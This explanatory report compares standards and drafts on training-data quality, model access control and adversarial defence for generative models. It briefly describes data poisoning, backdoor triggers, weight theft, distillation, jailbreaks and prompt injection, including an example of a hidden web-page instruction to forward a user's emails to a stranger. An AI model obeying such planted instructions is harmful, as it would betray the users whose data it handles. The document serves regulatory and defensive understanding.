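# Standards for training data, access control and adversarial defence in large language and generative models

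## What a standard is and where these requirements apply

A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets requirements or guidance for making, running or testing something. Standards specify, for example, the shape of a plug, the strength of a pressure vessel and the format of a video file. In the last few years, governments, standards bodies and groups of security specialists have begun to write standards for large language models, which produce text and computer code, and for related generative models that produce images, sound and video. These organisations want developers to know what data went into a model, control who can access the finished model, and defend it against people who try to make it misbehave.

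Most of these documents are recent, and several are still drafts. Nearly all are voluntary, at least at first. An open question for all of them is which requirements a standards writer can state precisely enough for someone who does not trust the developer to check.

### How a generative model is made, and where an attacker can act

A developer first collects data, such as web pages, books, code, images, licensed material and examples written by paid workers. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of this data. Many image generators instead learn to recover a picture from noise. After each batch, a program slightly adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, to reduce its errors. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run and alter the model.

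Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected dataset, such as sample conversations, human ratings of answers, and requests that the model should refuse. This step turns a text predictor into an assistant, and developers also use it to train many of the safeguards into the model.

The weights then sit as files on servers. Some developers publish them for anyone to download, while others keep them and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send inputs and receive outputs without holding the weights. The model usually receives a system prompt, a standing instruction about tone and rules, before the user's words. Many models can now also use tools to search the web, open files or run code, and whatever the tools return enters the same stream of input as the user's request.

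An attacker can act at almost every link of this chain. The earliest attack is data poisoning, which means putting malicious material into the training data to change how the trained model behaves. The aim may be to reduce the model's quality generally or to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Because developers take so much data from the open web, an attacker does not need to break into any system to poison it. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European Standard from ETSI, one of the EU's three official standards bodies, warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

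Model weights are a target for theft. Someone who exfiltrates them, meaning they copy them out of a protected system without authorisation, has the entire product and can then fine-tune the safeguards away. An API customer has no access to the weights but can collect outputs in bulk and train another model on them, which is called distillation. CEN and CENELEC, the other two official bodies, work jointly on AI. Their draft standard, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, classes both direct copying and copying by repeated queries as "model theft". The defences have little in common, because physically securing the servers does not stop a customer from collecting outputs with a script.

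The remaining requirements apply to the model's inputs. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model produces something its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. For example, a web page might contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, to forward the user's emails to a stranger.

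The terminology is not yet settled, so requirements that look the same in two documents may differ. CEN-CENELEC distinguish "direct" from "indirect" prompt injection, and the direct kind covers much of what others call jailbreaking. Their definition of data poisoning also covers data that a model retrieves while in use, whereas ETSI limit the term to training datasets. If a deployed assistant retrieves a planted web page, that counts as data poisoning under CEN-CENELEC's definition but not under ETSI's.

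### Laws, standards, codes and company policies

A law binds everyone within its scope, and an authority can punish a breach. The most far-reaching law in this field is the EU's AI Act of 2024. It already places duties on providers of general-purpose models, the broad models behind chatbots. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The Act mostly sets required results and processes and leaves the method open. For example, a provider must make a high-risk system resilient to attack, but the Act contains no engineering test for resilience.

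Harmonised standards are meant to fill that gap. The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that names the articles needing support. Their joint committee on AI drafts a text, with an annex that maps its clauses to the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission examine the mapping. National standards bodies comment on the draft during the enquiry stage and then vote. The standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). After that, a provider that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities start by assuming that it meets the articles the standard supports. A provider may use a different method, but must then show that it is adequate.

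The first citation for the AI Act came only in autumn 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems, meaning a company's internal procedures for design, documentation and control. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates the start of the presumption of conformity to 14 October. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption covers only Article 17 of the Act. A company could meet EN 18286 in full without anyone finding out how well its model resists jailbreaks.

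The other standards are late. Legislators cited the delay as one reason for amending the Act through the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk deadlines. To catch up, CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, with comments from the enquiry held for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves time, but providers may rely on a first edition that does not yet address those comments. The process has also drawn complaints about openness, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request for the Commission to improve it. A wider reform would cut the average time for writing a European standard from about six years to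 four, as reported in Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026), but four years would still be a long time for a standard on attacks against language models, and the proposal is still before the European Parliament and the Council.

A voluntary standard can read much the same but does not carry the presumption of conformity. The ETSI text is voluntary. Because it is a European Standard, national standards bodies had to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own by 30 September 2026, but companies do not have to follow it.

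A code of practice is usually a looser document, which a government or a panel of experts writes and companies choose whether to follow or sign. Signing the EU's code for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it apply regardless, and following the code is a recognised way for a provider to show that it meets them. The code also affects the last kind of document, a company's own policy, which a company ordinarily writes for itself and can later rewrite. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) describes how signatories must set out in their own Safety and Security Frameworks who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management and who provides assurance. Signatories must therefore have such a document, though they still choose most of its wording.

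A voluntary standard can gain force when it is cited under a law, or when a government makes compliance a condition of purchase. The US Defense Department does the latter for cloud companies that handle secret information, using a standard called Impact Level 6. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unsigned prototype website, Impact Level 6 draws on SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, which are specific technical or organisational safeguards.

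Private contracts can also extend a standard's reach, though less visibly. Under the ETSI standard, a developer that uses an outside provider must carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider also follows the standard. Contracts with cloud companies should support compliance. One large customer that adopts the standard can therefore impose it on a chain of suppliers that never chose it. Customers' expectations can have the same effect without a contract clause. Mondaq's *The EU’s New AI Transparency Rules* suggests that a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, also voluntary, may become a benchmark for customers as well as regulators.

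### The main instruments

The ETSI standard is based on the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which officials wrote with an ETSI standard in mind and published in January 2025. ETSI issued its version as a technical specification that April. It then consulted national bodies, as ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes, and adopted the specification as a European Standard in December 2025.

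The draft standard under the AI Act closest to this report's subject is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity ("pr" marks a draft). It addresses high-risk systems, although others may use it. About one of its roughly twelve pages on protective measures covers threats specific to generative models. Its catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. If citation then took three months, as it did for EN 18286, the presumption of conformity would begin in April 2027, eight months before the first high-risk duties apply. A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went to enquiry in May 2026.

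In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing overlays, which are sets of changes and additions that adapt SP 800-53 to particular kinds of system. NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. It plans to cover five use cases, including language-model assistants, agents and controls for developers. In October NIST listed a concept paper and one annotated outline, which covers predictive AI, so the parts on generative models have hardly begun.

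*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is also an overlay on SP 800-53. Its name refers to security level 5 on a scale published in 2024 by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Protection at that level could plausibly stop the most capable states. A non-profit task force with members from AI laboratories, data-centre operators and government produced the text. Although it is titled a standard, no recognised standards body has adopted it. Its first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

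The international bodies ISO and IEC supply much of the shared vocabulary and the general management standards. ISO/IEC 27090, which covers attacks against AI systems, was still a draft when CEN-CENELEC borrowed definitions from it in May 2026. China has its own national standards, marked GB if they are mandatory and GB/T if they are recommended.

| Instrument | Issuing body | Status, December 2026 | Areas covered | Binding force |
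|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Adopted December 2025 | Data, access, attacks | Voluntary; can bind by contract |
| EN 18286 | CEN-CENELEC | Published; cited in October 2026 | Quality management | Voluntary; presumption for Article 17 |
| prEN 18282, prEN 18228 | CEN-CENELEC | Drafts; enquiry opened May 2026 | Cybersecurity; risk management | None yet |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts; endorsed by the European Commission | In use | Systemic risk, security, transparency, copyright | Voluntary; helps show compliance with the AI Act |
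| SP 800-53 overlays | NIST | Concept paper and one outline | Training data, weights, model configuration | None yet |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 27001, 27090 | ISO and IEC | First two published; 27090 a draft in May 2026 | Terms; security management; attacks on AI | Voluntary |
| National standards | China's standards authorities | Several published | Training data, content safety | GB mandatory; GB/T recommended |
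| SL5 draft | SL5 Task Force (Thiergart and colleagues) | Version 0.1, March 2026 | Mainly weights; also data screening | None |

### What an outsider could check

Standardisation assumes that independent parties can apply the same method and get consistent results, as two laboratories should when they measure the same cable. Bisconti and Galisai argue that this is harder to achieve with AI. The same model can answer the same input differently on successive runs. Engineers can suppress the variation by fixing random seeds and software versions, but the test then no longer resembles the service customers use. Providers often depend on data that somebody else collected and documented badly. Models also change after release, so last month's result may describe a system that is no longer running.

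Their remedy is to require stable measurements instead of identical outputs. For instance, a failure rate should stay within a stated range when another laboratory repeats the test under slightly different conditions. That seems roughly right for accuracy. Security is harder because the failure rate depends on how hard an attacker tries. Bisconti and Galisai propose that testers use libraries of realistic threats and update them periodically. This helps, but the libraries contain only attacks that people already know about.

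Much of the scheme relies on the provider assembling evidence for an assessor to read, so it matters which parts of that evidence could be false without anyone noticing. If a developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the model weights (a short fingerprint computed from the file), anyone who downloads the weights can confirm that they match the released version. A record of where the training data came from is just as easy to specify, but the developer writes it, so an assessor may not be able to tell whether it is accurate. A duty to "withstand" attacks means very little until someone specifies which attacks, how many attempts, and what rate of success is too high.

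CEN-CENELEC offer the European cybersecurity draft as a source of objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure is adequate. But under the draft's introduction, a provider that finds a technique not reasonably attainable may use another, as long as it justifies the choice in its own technical documentation.

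## How a requirement is worded so that it can be checked

A provider's own justification is weak evidence. The wording of the requirement largely determines whether an assessor can get anything better. ETSI's EN 304 223 is a convenient example because it is short, free to download and touches on data, access and attacks. It has 13 principles, grouped into five phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The principles contain 72 numbered provisions, most of them a sentence or two long.

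### "Shall", "should" and who has to act

In an ETSI document, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation has to meet to claim that it follows the standard. "Should" marks a recommendation, which the organisation can decline and still make the claim. ETSI allows "must" only in direct quotations, so readers don't have to wonder whether it is stronger than "shall". Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain "shall" and the other 23 contain only "should".

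ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. System operators "shall" log what the system and its users do but only "should" analyse the logs, so a company could conform without ever looking at them. Similarly, developers "shall" test a model for security before they release it, but ETSI only recommends using independent testers and testing again after a major update, although both would make the results more informative.

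The requirements fall mainly on three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, so a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model is a developer. System operators deploy a system within their own infrastructure or maintain it. Data custodians control data permissions and integrity, or set the policies for how data is used. One company can have several of these roles, and an assessor has to establish who has which before checking anything.

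It can be hard to identify a model's data custodians. ETSI expects a model to have several, because some of its data may come from public databases. Read literally, the definition could include the maintainers of a database who have never heard of the model trained on it. Another difficulty is that one provision uses "shall" to require end-users to protect sensitive data, such as training data, from unauthorised access, which an assessor who visits the developer can hardly check.

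### Three provisions, and what an assessor would ask for

Provision 5.1.2-2 obliges developers and system operators to design and build AI systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks", as well as unexpected inputs and system failure. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes, and counts data poisoning as one type. The duty therefore covers users who try jailbreaks, outsiders who hide instructions in web pages, and people who plant documents in the training data.

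An assessor would ask for the developer's threat model (a list of likely attacks and the parts of the system they would hit), design documents that match each threat with a safeguard, and reports of attack tests. Two assessors could still reach different verdicts on the same system. Suppose the developer's testers tried 500 known jailbreaks and 10 of them worked. One assessor may take "withstand" to mean resisting nearly all known attacks, and pass the system. Another may give a skilled tester a week with it, receive a method that works almost every time, and fail it. The provision's wording allows both readings. ETSI acknowledges elsewhere in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls people apply, so "withstand" cannot mean that no attack ever succeeds, but the standard gives no figure for how many successes are too many.

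Under the narrower Provision 5.2.2-2, a developer that offers an API to outsiders shall apply controls that mitigate attacks made through it. ETSI's example is a limit on how fast a customer can query the model, which slows down anyone trying to reverse engineer or poison it. Because this is only an example, a developer could conform by using another control instead.

To check a requirement to mitigate attacks, an assessor would ask which attacks the developer considered and which control addresses each one. The assessor could also test a rate limit by sending requests faster than the stated limit and checking whether the server refuses them. Two assessors should agree on whether the limit exists and works, but they could easily disagree on whether it mitigates an attack. For example, a limit of 10,000 requests a minute for each account may not hinder someone copying the model, especially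 if they have a hundred accounts. Because "mitigate" only means "reduce", nearly any working control would meet the requirement on a lenient reading.

Provision 5.2.4-2.1, on records of training data from public sources, has the most precise wording of the three. The records should contain at least the source of the data, such as the web address of a scraped page, and the date and time the developer obtained it. If someone later reports that a page was poisoned, the developer can look up whether the page was in the training data at the time.

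An assessor could draw documents at random from the training set and look up each one in the records. If all 300 documents in a sample had entries, the assessor could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of all the documents lacked one. A second assessor with a different sample would get a slightly different count, but only by chance, and the likely size of the difference is easy to calculate. The two would almost always agree on whether the records are complete, though a complete entry can still be false.

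This provision is a recommendation ("should"). Its parent, 5.2.4-2, is a requirement ("shall"), but it only obliges developers to document how they obtained public data, where it came from and how the model uses it. A developer might write one paragraph saying it crawled the public web over two years, and assessors could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough. Even perfect records would not stop a poisoning attack, though they help with the investigation afterwards.

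The provision that comes closest to requiring a secure system is the hardest to check, and the easiest to check concerns the contents of a log. ETSI can write a strict yes-or-no requirement where the subject allows it. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), the specification TS 104 033 prohibits remote access to root-level accounts, which have full control of a machine. An assessor can check this by trying to log in remotely as root. The specification also calls for platforms to detect attacks on running models, but here the assessor must again ask how many attacks, and how well hidden. Language models have no setting that turns on resistance to manipulation, which is a matter of degree.

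### What cost and risk tolerance do to comparisons

Provision 5.1.3-1.3 adds a further difficulty because it requires system operators to apply controls to the risks they have identified, but lets them weigh considerations that include the cost of those controls, in line with their own corporate risk tolerance. For example, a hospital and a small retailer might deploy the same model and identify the same prompt-injection risk. The hospital pays for a filter and has staff review the model's actions, while the retailer decides that this would cost too much and accepts the risk. Both can conform, because the assessor checks each organisation's decisions against that organisation's own risk tolerance.

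Some flexibility of this kind is probably unavoidable in a baseline for everyone from banks to corner shops. But readers cannot compare two statements of conformity unless they know the tolerance behind each, and ETSI does not require anyone to publish it. The next provision partly remedies this by requiring developers to tell system operators about threats that they cannot resolve, and operators to tell end-users. That duty does not seem to cover threats that the operator could have paid to resolve but chose not to.

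Developers have some discretion in how they protect weights. The standard requires "proportionate protections" if the weights could be confidential, but it gives no scale for judging what is proportionate.

### The missing assessment method

A standard can make its requirements more precise by listing other documents as normative references, which makes their contents necessary for applying it. EN 304 223 has no normative references. All 25 of its references, including NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, are informative, so conformity does not depend on them. An assessor therefore could not fail a developer merely for ignoring an attack in NIST's taxonomy.

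One of these informative references is ETSI TS 104 216, on conformance assessment for EN 304 223. ETSI describes it in one sentence as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the standard's provisions, but gives no method. TS 104 216 was still in development in January 2026, according to an announcement on the public-sector news site Wired-Gov. Until assessors have a shared method, each has to decide what counts as enough evidence. Even if it is published, TS 104 216 would remain optional under the present edition of the standard.

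Other companion documents may help a little. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives examples of how to implement the provisions, though ETSI published it seven months before adopting the European Standard. When ETSI announced the standard, it also promised a report on generative AI, TR 104 159, with "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. The announced topics include deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, but not jailbreaks or prompt injection.

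*Certification and evaluation*, a list of standards by KIOS, a research centre in Cyprus, includes an ETSI methodology from February 2025 for testing systems based on machine learning. EN 304 223 does not cite the methodology.

### Controls with blanks to fill

Many controls in SP 800-53, the US control catalogue, contain blanks called organisation-defined parameters. In a control on scanning for vulnerabilities, for instance, the organisation writes in how often it will scan. If it writes "monthly", an assessor can check for twelve scan reports from the past year. Each control also comes with a discussion, which explains it without adding requirements.

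According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, anyone writing an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them for unusual risks, add guidance for a particular application and set the values that the controls leave blank.

Filling in the blanks makes an overlay easier to check, but so far NIST has done little of this for AI. The annotated outline on predictive AI by NIST (2026) proposes new values for the scanning control. Organisations would scan when they deploy a system, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". An assessor could check the first two against a list of deployments and changes, though there would be some disagreement about which changes were significant. The last value is still a blank, because it leaves each organisation to set its own interval.

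The outline has the same weakness in its control on quality metrics, which may include resilience against known types of attack. NIST does not expect organisations to deploy a model that misses the metrics, but each organisation defines its own, so a company that sets low targets would pass easily. NIST adds discussion to all 11 controls that the outline covers in detail and fills a blank in one, but it does not change the wording of any requirement. These additions could help an engineer who wants to do the job well, but they give an assessor little more to hold a reluctant company to.

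Even so, the blanks have an advantage over ETSI's wording because an organisation has to write down a value. That value still depends on the organisation's risk tolerance, but a customer can compare it with another supplier's or insist on a stricter one. NIST also proposes to link each control to specific attacks in its taxonomy, so a reader can see which threat the control is meant to address.

All of this is still a plan. NIST aimed to issue drafts of a general overview and the predictive AI volume by the third quarter of the US fiscal year, which ended in June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027. The timetable has apparently slipped, because the project page listed nothing later than the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October to announce the new name. The volumes on generative models and developers are planned for later.

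The series assumes that a breach would have "moderate" impact and that the organisation already has the matching set of ordinary controls. That may suit a company that uses AI to predict when machines will break down, one of the outline's two examples, but "moderate" seems low for a developer whose model weights a foreign state might want to steal. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption.

### What the European draft promises

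prEN 18282, with its promise of objective criteria, is more ambitious. CEN-CENELEC are writing it to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, on cybersecurity. The draft covers five problems: poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs that cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself. For each, it has separate clauses on preventing an attack, detecting it, responding to it, resolving it and limiting its effects. A provider that had only a filter against bad inputs would therefore still have to consider what to do when the filter failed.

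The chapter on testing also has clauses on resistance to poisoning, on red-team exercises (in which testers play the attacker) and on what testers should assume the attacker knows, which can decide the result. Its last clause is called "Acceptance criteria", but according to the table of contents, it shares a single page with two other clauses on testing and the start of the next chapter. That leaves hardly any room for a pass mark for each kind of attack and system. More likely, providers will set their own criteria and explain them.

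If providers set their own targets, the criteria would be objective only in a limited sense. An assessor could confirm that a provider had met its target, as with NIST's quality metrics, but two providers could have very different targets. The repeatable measurements that Bisconti and Galisai propose would still need a shared test, and the draft cannot take one from another standard because it has no normative references. The text may still change before publication.

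### Process requirements and outcome requirements

Most of ETSI's provisions are process requirements, which require somebody to do or document something, such as keep a log. An outcome requirement sets a result that the system has to reach, such as a maximum attack success rate (the share of attempts in which an attacker gets what they want). "Withstand adversarial attacks" is an outcome requirement, but it is vague because it gives no number to measure the system against.

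Process requirements last longer than rules that name a particular defence, which could soon oblige companies to maintain something useless. A duty to record where data came from still applies after someone invents a new jailbreak, and it applies equally to a chatbot and an image generator. In the draft's introduction, CEN-CENELEC similarly warn that security techniques are still changing and are not equally mature for every type of system.

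A company can follow every required procedure and still release a model whose safeguards an amateur can bypass in an afternoon. Assessors may also come to judge the documentation instead of the model. This is a serious problem for adversarial defence, where more effort does not reliably produce better protection. It matters less for record-keeping, because the record is most of what the requirement is meant to produce.

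Outcome requirements measure security more directly and leave developers free to choose their methods. But an attack success rate means little without the test conditions. If a single jailbreak attempt works 1 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of 1 per cent could therefore describe a fairly safe system or a fairly weak one, depending on how often attackers can try. Developers can also train a model to pass a published test without making it much harder to attack in other ways.

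Results also go out of date. When it launched TS 104 008, a specification for continuous assessment, ETSI (2026) argued that one-off audits are no longer enough. Automated checks after every update would detect that a model had become weaker, but only against known attacks.

A sensible compromise is for the standard to specify how to run the test and require the developer to report the result, while a regulator or customer sets the acceptable rate of successful attacks and revises it as attacks improve. Developers would still be tempted to hire weak attackers, so the standard would also have to specify the testers' time, skill and access. ETSI's provision on testing before release would need only a few more words to require developers to report which attacks the testers tried, how many attempts they made, what they knew about the defences and how often they succeeded.

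## Requirements on the quality of training data

Training data is easier to test than resistance to attack because a dataset does not change in response to inspection. A standard can therefore specify both a test and a pass mark with some confidence, as one Chinese national standard does. This requires first deciding what to count.

Data quality means fitness for a stated use. Recordings full of slang and background noise would be good for training a program that transcribes phone calls but poor for training one that reads the news aloud. A requirement for "high-quality data" therefore has no clear meaning until someone specifies the use and the measurable properties that make up quality.

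### Six measurable properties

| Property | Possible measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of labels | Share of a random sample on which a second annotator disagrees | Mistakes that both annotators make |
| Duplication | Share of documents that closely match another document | The same content in different words |
| Coverage of languages and groups | Each group's share of the text, compared with its share of expected users | Whether the text about a group is accurate or fair |
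| Harmful or illegal content | Share of a random sample that reviewers reject, using a written list | Anything the list omits |
| Personal data | Share of items that identify someone without consent or another legal basis | People whom a reader could identify only by combining items |
| Overlap with test sets | Share of test questions that also appear in the training data | Paraphrased and translated questions |

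Labels are the tags or ratings that people attach to data. Some have a right answer, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. Annotators can reasonably disagree about others, such as whether a reply is rude, so a high rate of disagreement on those labels doesn't mean the annotators were careless.

To find near-duplicates, a developer can split each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. If two news reports share 90 runs and contain 110 distinct runs in total, their similarity is 90/110, or 0.82. They would count as duplicates under a limit of 0.8 but not 0.9, so two developers using different limits could truthfully report different duplication rates for the same corpus.

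Some repetition in training data is deliberate. A developer might well repeat a good textbook, for example. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand ask only that data contain no "unintentional" duplicates. But an assessor who finds forty copies of the textbook can't tell whether the repetition was intentional unless the developer has recorded which sources it repeats.

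Overlap between training data and test sets matters because a model trained on a test's questions and answers may score well by recalling them. A search for long matching strings finds copied questions but can miss translated ones, which may share no strings with the originals.

### What ISO/IEC 5259 and Article 10 ask for

The main international reference is the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024), a draft that would adopt Part 2 unchanged in Europe, lists quality properties and provides measures for them and guidance on reporting the results. Part 3 contains the requirements, which cover the process for managing quality. The scope in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) excludes detailed methods and metrics. For Part 4, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) describes common ways of organising the work, including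 how to label training data.

None of these scopes includes a minimum score, so an organisation with modest targets could probably follow part 3 with poor data, much as it could with NIST's quality metrics. The series is still useful because companies that use the same measures can at least compare results.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used to train, validate and test AI systems, but only high-risk ones. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, sets out the article's text as it stood before the 2026 amendments. Its second paragraph requires providers to have suitable practices for design choices, the origin of data, cleaning and labelling, assumptions about what the data measure, possible biases, and gaps. Under the third paragraph, datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent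 possible", complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. Datasets can meet these criteria individually or in combination. Under the fourth paragraph, the data must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system, as far as its intended purpose requires.

Checking for bias can require sensitive data. To check whether a hiring system treats ethnic groups equally, a provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law specially protects. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data would not suffice. The 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for some of this processing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm VdA notes that legislators reinstated the strict-necessity test.

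Davenport, who convenes the European working group on data, said in June 2025 that the group was not standardising this paragraph because it grants a permission instead of imposing a duty, and because the committee had no established practice to draw on. He asked in particular how anyone would standardise "strictly necessary".

### The European draft on datasets

The group is instead writing prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets. The project began in September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. The draft is meant to define metrics and methods for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, properties that closely match the terms of Article 10.

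Davenport's outline of the June 2025 version lists separate chapters on raw data, annotations, and the release, maintenance and retirement of datasets. The sections on poisoning and bias refer readers to the companion standards. One chapter covers the "semantic independence" of test data. This presumably means test questions should differ from the training data in meaning as well as wording, which would address the case of the translated exam question.

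The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the group had reviewed the draft at a three-day workshop and hoped to send it to the European Commission by 15 June, ahead of the public enquiry. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed the standard as under development.

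The enquiry can be a serious obstacle. ETUC reports that the draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, drew 1,288 comments and won too little national support at that stage to skip the final vote. prEN 18284 has to define "representative" and could easily attract as many comments. If it meets the same resistance, it may not be ready when the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027.

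### "Representative" and "free of errors" on the open web

Article 10's terms suit a system with a single task. For a program that detects fractures in X-rays, an assessor can check whether the data are representative by comparing the patients in them with those at the hospitals that will use the program, and can check for errors by comparing the labels with later scans.

A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so there is no single population for its data to represent. A developer may sell the same model for a chatbot that answers questions about Danish housing benefit and for an assistant that writes English product descriptions. If 1 per cent of the training corpus is in Danish, that may be far too little for the chatbot and more than enough for the assistant.

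The requirement that data be "free of errors" is also hard to apply. A web page from 2015 may give a tax rate that was correct then and is wrong now. Deleting every false statement would remove most novels. It would also remove bad medical advice from a forum thread where a doctor later corrects it, though a model could learn something useful from the whole exchange.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn against assuming that web-scale datasets are clean or accurate. They advise users to verify "as much as possible" that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material. This wording, like Article 10's "to the best extent possible", reflects that perfection is unattainable but does not specify how much effort is enough.

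Article 10 applies to the high-risk system, which has an intended purpose that can be assessed. But a company that builds a hiring tool on another developer's model has usually never seen the pre-training data, so it can check only the data it adds for fine-tuning and testing. Bisconti and Galisai argue that requiring providers to control all their data would block legitimate development, but that ignoring data would not produce trustworthy systems. They would require more evidence as the risk increases, and leave numerical thresholds to separate standards for sectors such as medicine and transport.

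That seems right for the hiring tool but helps less with the underlying model, which belongs to no sector. For a general corpus, a standard could drop the word "representative" and instead require the developer to publish the corpus's makeup, such as the percentage of text in each language. The company building the hiring tool could then judge whether the model suits its purpose. The developer of the underlying model could also adopt the European standards voluntarily. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* points out that companies can use them whatever their risk level.

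### China's numerical limits

GB/T 45654-2025, on the basic safety of generative AI services, is far more definite. It took effect in November 2025, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University has translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). As a GB/T standard it is a recommendation, but its introduction links it to the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion, which gives companies a practical reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the many organisations that helped draft it.

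Before collecting data from a source, such as a website's domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider must not collect from that source. After collection, it must check another sample, and it must not train on the data if that sample exceeds the same limit. It must then filter all the remaining data.

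An appendix explains how to test the data. For each type of data, such as text or images, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 per cent must pass. Software then checks at least 10 per cent of all the data, using keywords or classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories), and at least 98 per cent must pass. Data that fails either test is non-compliant. The 5 per cent limit is a requirement in the main text, while the appendix that sets the 96 and 98 per cent pass rates is "for reference".

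When people label data to teach the model ordinary tasks, reviewers must check a sample from each batch and send the batch back if they find inaccurate content. Each item labelled to make the model safer needs approval from at least one reviewer. This is a sensible use of limited staff time, since full review is practical only for smaller datasets.

The definition of bad content is broad and partly political. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an earlier official document in ETO AGORA, defines "illegal and unhealthy information" by reference to 20 types listed in China's rules on online content. In the new standard, the term mainly covers 29 risks, including discrimination, defamation, breaches of privacy, incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the "national image". According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications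 for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, the draft of a companion standard on pre-training and fine-tuning data treats censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety.

Another country could adopt the sampling rules with a different list of risks, but a reviewer would still need to be able to recognise them. One of the 29 risks is infringement of intellectual property, and a reviewer reading a paragraph usually can't tell whether the website had permission to publish it.

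### What a sample of 4,000 can establish

The manual check is a form of acceptance sampling, which factories use to decide whether to accept a batch of goods after inspecting some of them. Suppose that exactly 96 per cent of the 4,000 sampled items pass. The standard error, which measures how much the result varies by chance between samples, is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000), or about 0.31 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.6 points, in each direction, so the pass rate of the whole corpus is probably between 95.4 and 96.6 per cent.

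The size of the corpus hardly affects this calculation. A sample of 4,000 is about as informative for ten billion documents as for one million, provided that every document has the same chance of selection.

The test also separates good corpora from bad ones fairly sharply, so 4,000 items are plenty for common defects. A corpus in which 3.5 per cent of items are bad would pass about 96 per cent of the time. With 4 per cent bad items it would pass roughly half the time, with 4.5 per cent about 7 per cent of the time, and with 5 per cent almost never.

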